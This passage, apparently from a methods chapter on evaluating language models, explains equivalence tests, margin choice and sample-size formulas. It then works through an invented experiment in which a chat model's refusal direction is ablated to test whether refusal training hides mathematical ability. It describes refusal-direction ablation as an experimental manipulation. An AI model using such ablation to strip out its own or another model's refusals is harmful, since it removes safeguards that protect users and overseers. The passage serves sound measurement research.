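Several of these controls depend on showing that a score stayed the same. As with the theory-of-mind scores, that requires the whole interval for the change to lie within a margin fixed in advance.

An equivalence test checks whether a change is smaller than a chosen margin m, using two one-sided tests. The first is meant to rule out a fall of m or more, and the second a rise of m or more. If each has a 5% error rate, both tests succeed exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and +m.

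Researchers need to justify the margin they choose. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale because that was about a fifth of a standard deviation and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. If researchers pick the margin after seeing the data, they can always find one that passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore uses such margins only to state which effects the data rule out, not to prove equivalence.

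A difference can be real and still too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did detectably better in one language, but by no more than 4.8 points, and all four passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. The test must also be able to fail when a difference does matter. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) included a design known to differ, and that design's interval lay entirely on one side of zero.

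How many questions this takes depends on how often the two models disagree. Score each question +1 if only the ablated model gets it right, −1 if only the original does, and 0 otherwise. If the models differ on a fraction d of the questions and there is no net change, the variance is d and the standard error over n questions is √(d/n). For an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, researchers need about

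n = d(1.645 + 1.282)²/m²

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.84 instead of 1.282. That gives the estimate only about a 60% chance of falling within the margin, because it can miss on either side.

Singh found that compressed models typically differ from their originals on about 14% of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. If ablation has a similar effect, a test with a 3-point margin needs about 1,330 questions (8.57 × 0.14/0.03²). With AIME's 30 problems, the 90% interval would extend about 11 points either way.

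The overall score can also change little while the results on many individual questions change. Across 1,707 comparisons, Singh found that the share of questions whose result changed was typically about five times the change in the overall score. In 145 comparisons the overall scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. An ablated model with an unchanged score may therefore have gained some abilities and lost others.

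Scoring rules need the same scrutiny. Singh rescored a model's existing GSM8K outputs with a different rule for finding the final answer, and the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### A worked experiment on mathematics

Suppose researchers suspect that refusal training is hiding some of a chat model's mathematical ability. They collect 1,500 problems that a model would have no reason to refuse, all with whole-number answers so that guessing rarely helps. They add 300 flawed problems for which the right response is that there is no answer. They use separate questions to choose the ablation, set a margin of 3 points, and check that every copy of the model receives identical text. They also save and reload an unedited copy, whose score must be within that margin of the original's.

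Here are four invented patterns of results, in per cent. The headings give the conclusion that each would support:

| Condition | Refusal hid an ability | Something fragile hid it | The model was reluctant to answer | Ablation changed the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Original, made to answer everything | 50 | 50 | 57 | 50 |
| Refusal direction ablated | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
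| Refusal component set to its harmless average | 57 | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| Matched random directions, average of 20 | 50 | 57 | 50 | 51 |
| Original, asked to work carefully | 57 | 57 | 51 | 50 |
| Flawed problems answered, original | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Flawed problems answered, ablated | 10 | 11 | 35 | 12 |

The rise from 50% to 58% is the same in every pattern, so only the other rows can tell them apart.

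**Refusal hid an ability.** In this case, the gain is specific to the refusal direction and doesn't depend on pushing the model below its harmless state. A prompt without hints also produces most of the gain in the original model. The researchers should then check whether ablation and the prompt solve the same problems. Suppose the original model failed 750 problems, of which ablation solves 165 and the prompt solves 150. If the two sets were unrelated, they would share about 165 × 150/750 = 33 problems. Sharing 120 would suggest a common cause, provided the overlap remains among problems of similar difficulty, since almost any improvement will solve the easiest problems first. To attribute the hidden ability to refusal training specifically, the researchers would also need to show that the model scored about 58% before that training.

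**Something fragile hid the ability.** In this case, ablating random directions works almost as well as ablating the refusal direction, so the refusal direction has no special role. The prompt result suggests that the model already had the ability. Before concluding that the edits released it, the researchers should apply the same random edits to a copy of the model that has no hidden ability.

**Ablation only made the model answer more often.** When the original model has to answer, it does nearly as well as the ablated one, so it could already solve these problems and ablation hasn't improved its reasoning. The ablated model also answers many more flawed problems, which indicates a lower threshold for answering.

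**Ablation changed the model.** The gain disappears when the refusal component is set to its average value on harmless prompts, and neither the prompt nor forced answers produce the gain in the original model. Most likely, the ablated model reaches its answers through a new computation that occurs only when activations leave their normal range. A better prompt might still reveal the ability in the original model, so this result doesn't prove that the original lacked it.

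The ablated model might also score only 51%. With disagreement on 14% of questions, the 90% interval for the change would be −0.6 to +2.6 points. This is within the 3-point margin, so the researchers could conclude that ablation changed the score by less than 3 points.

To conclude that there was nothing to release, researchers would also have to show that their method can detect a hidden ability worth eight percentage points. They could train a copy of the model to score 50% when its refusal signal is strong and 58% when the signal is weak, then ablate the refusal direction. If the copy still scored 50%, the 51% in the main experiment would be very weak evidence of what the original model can do.
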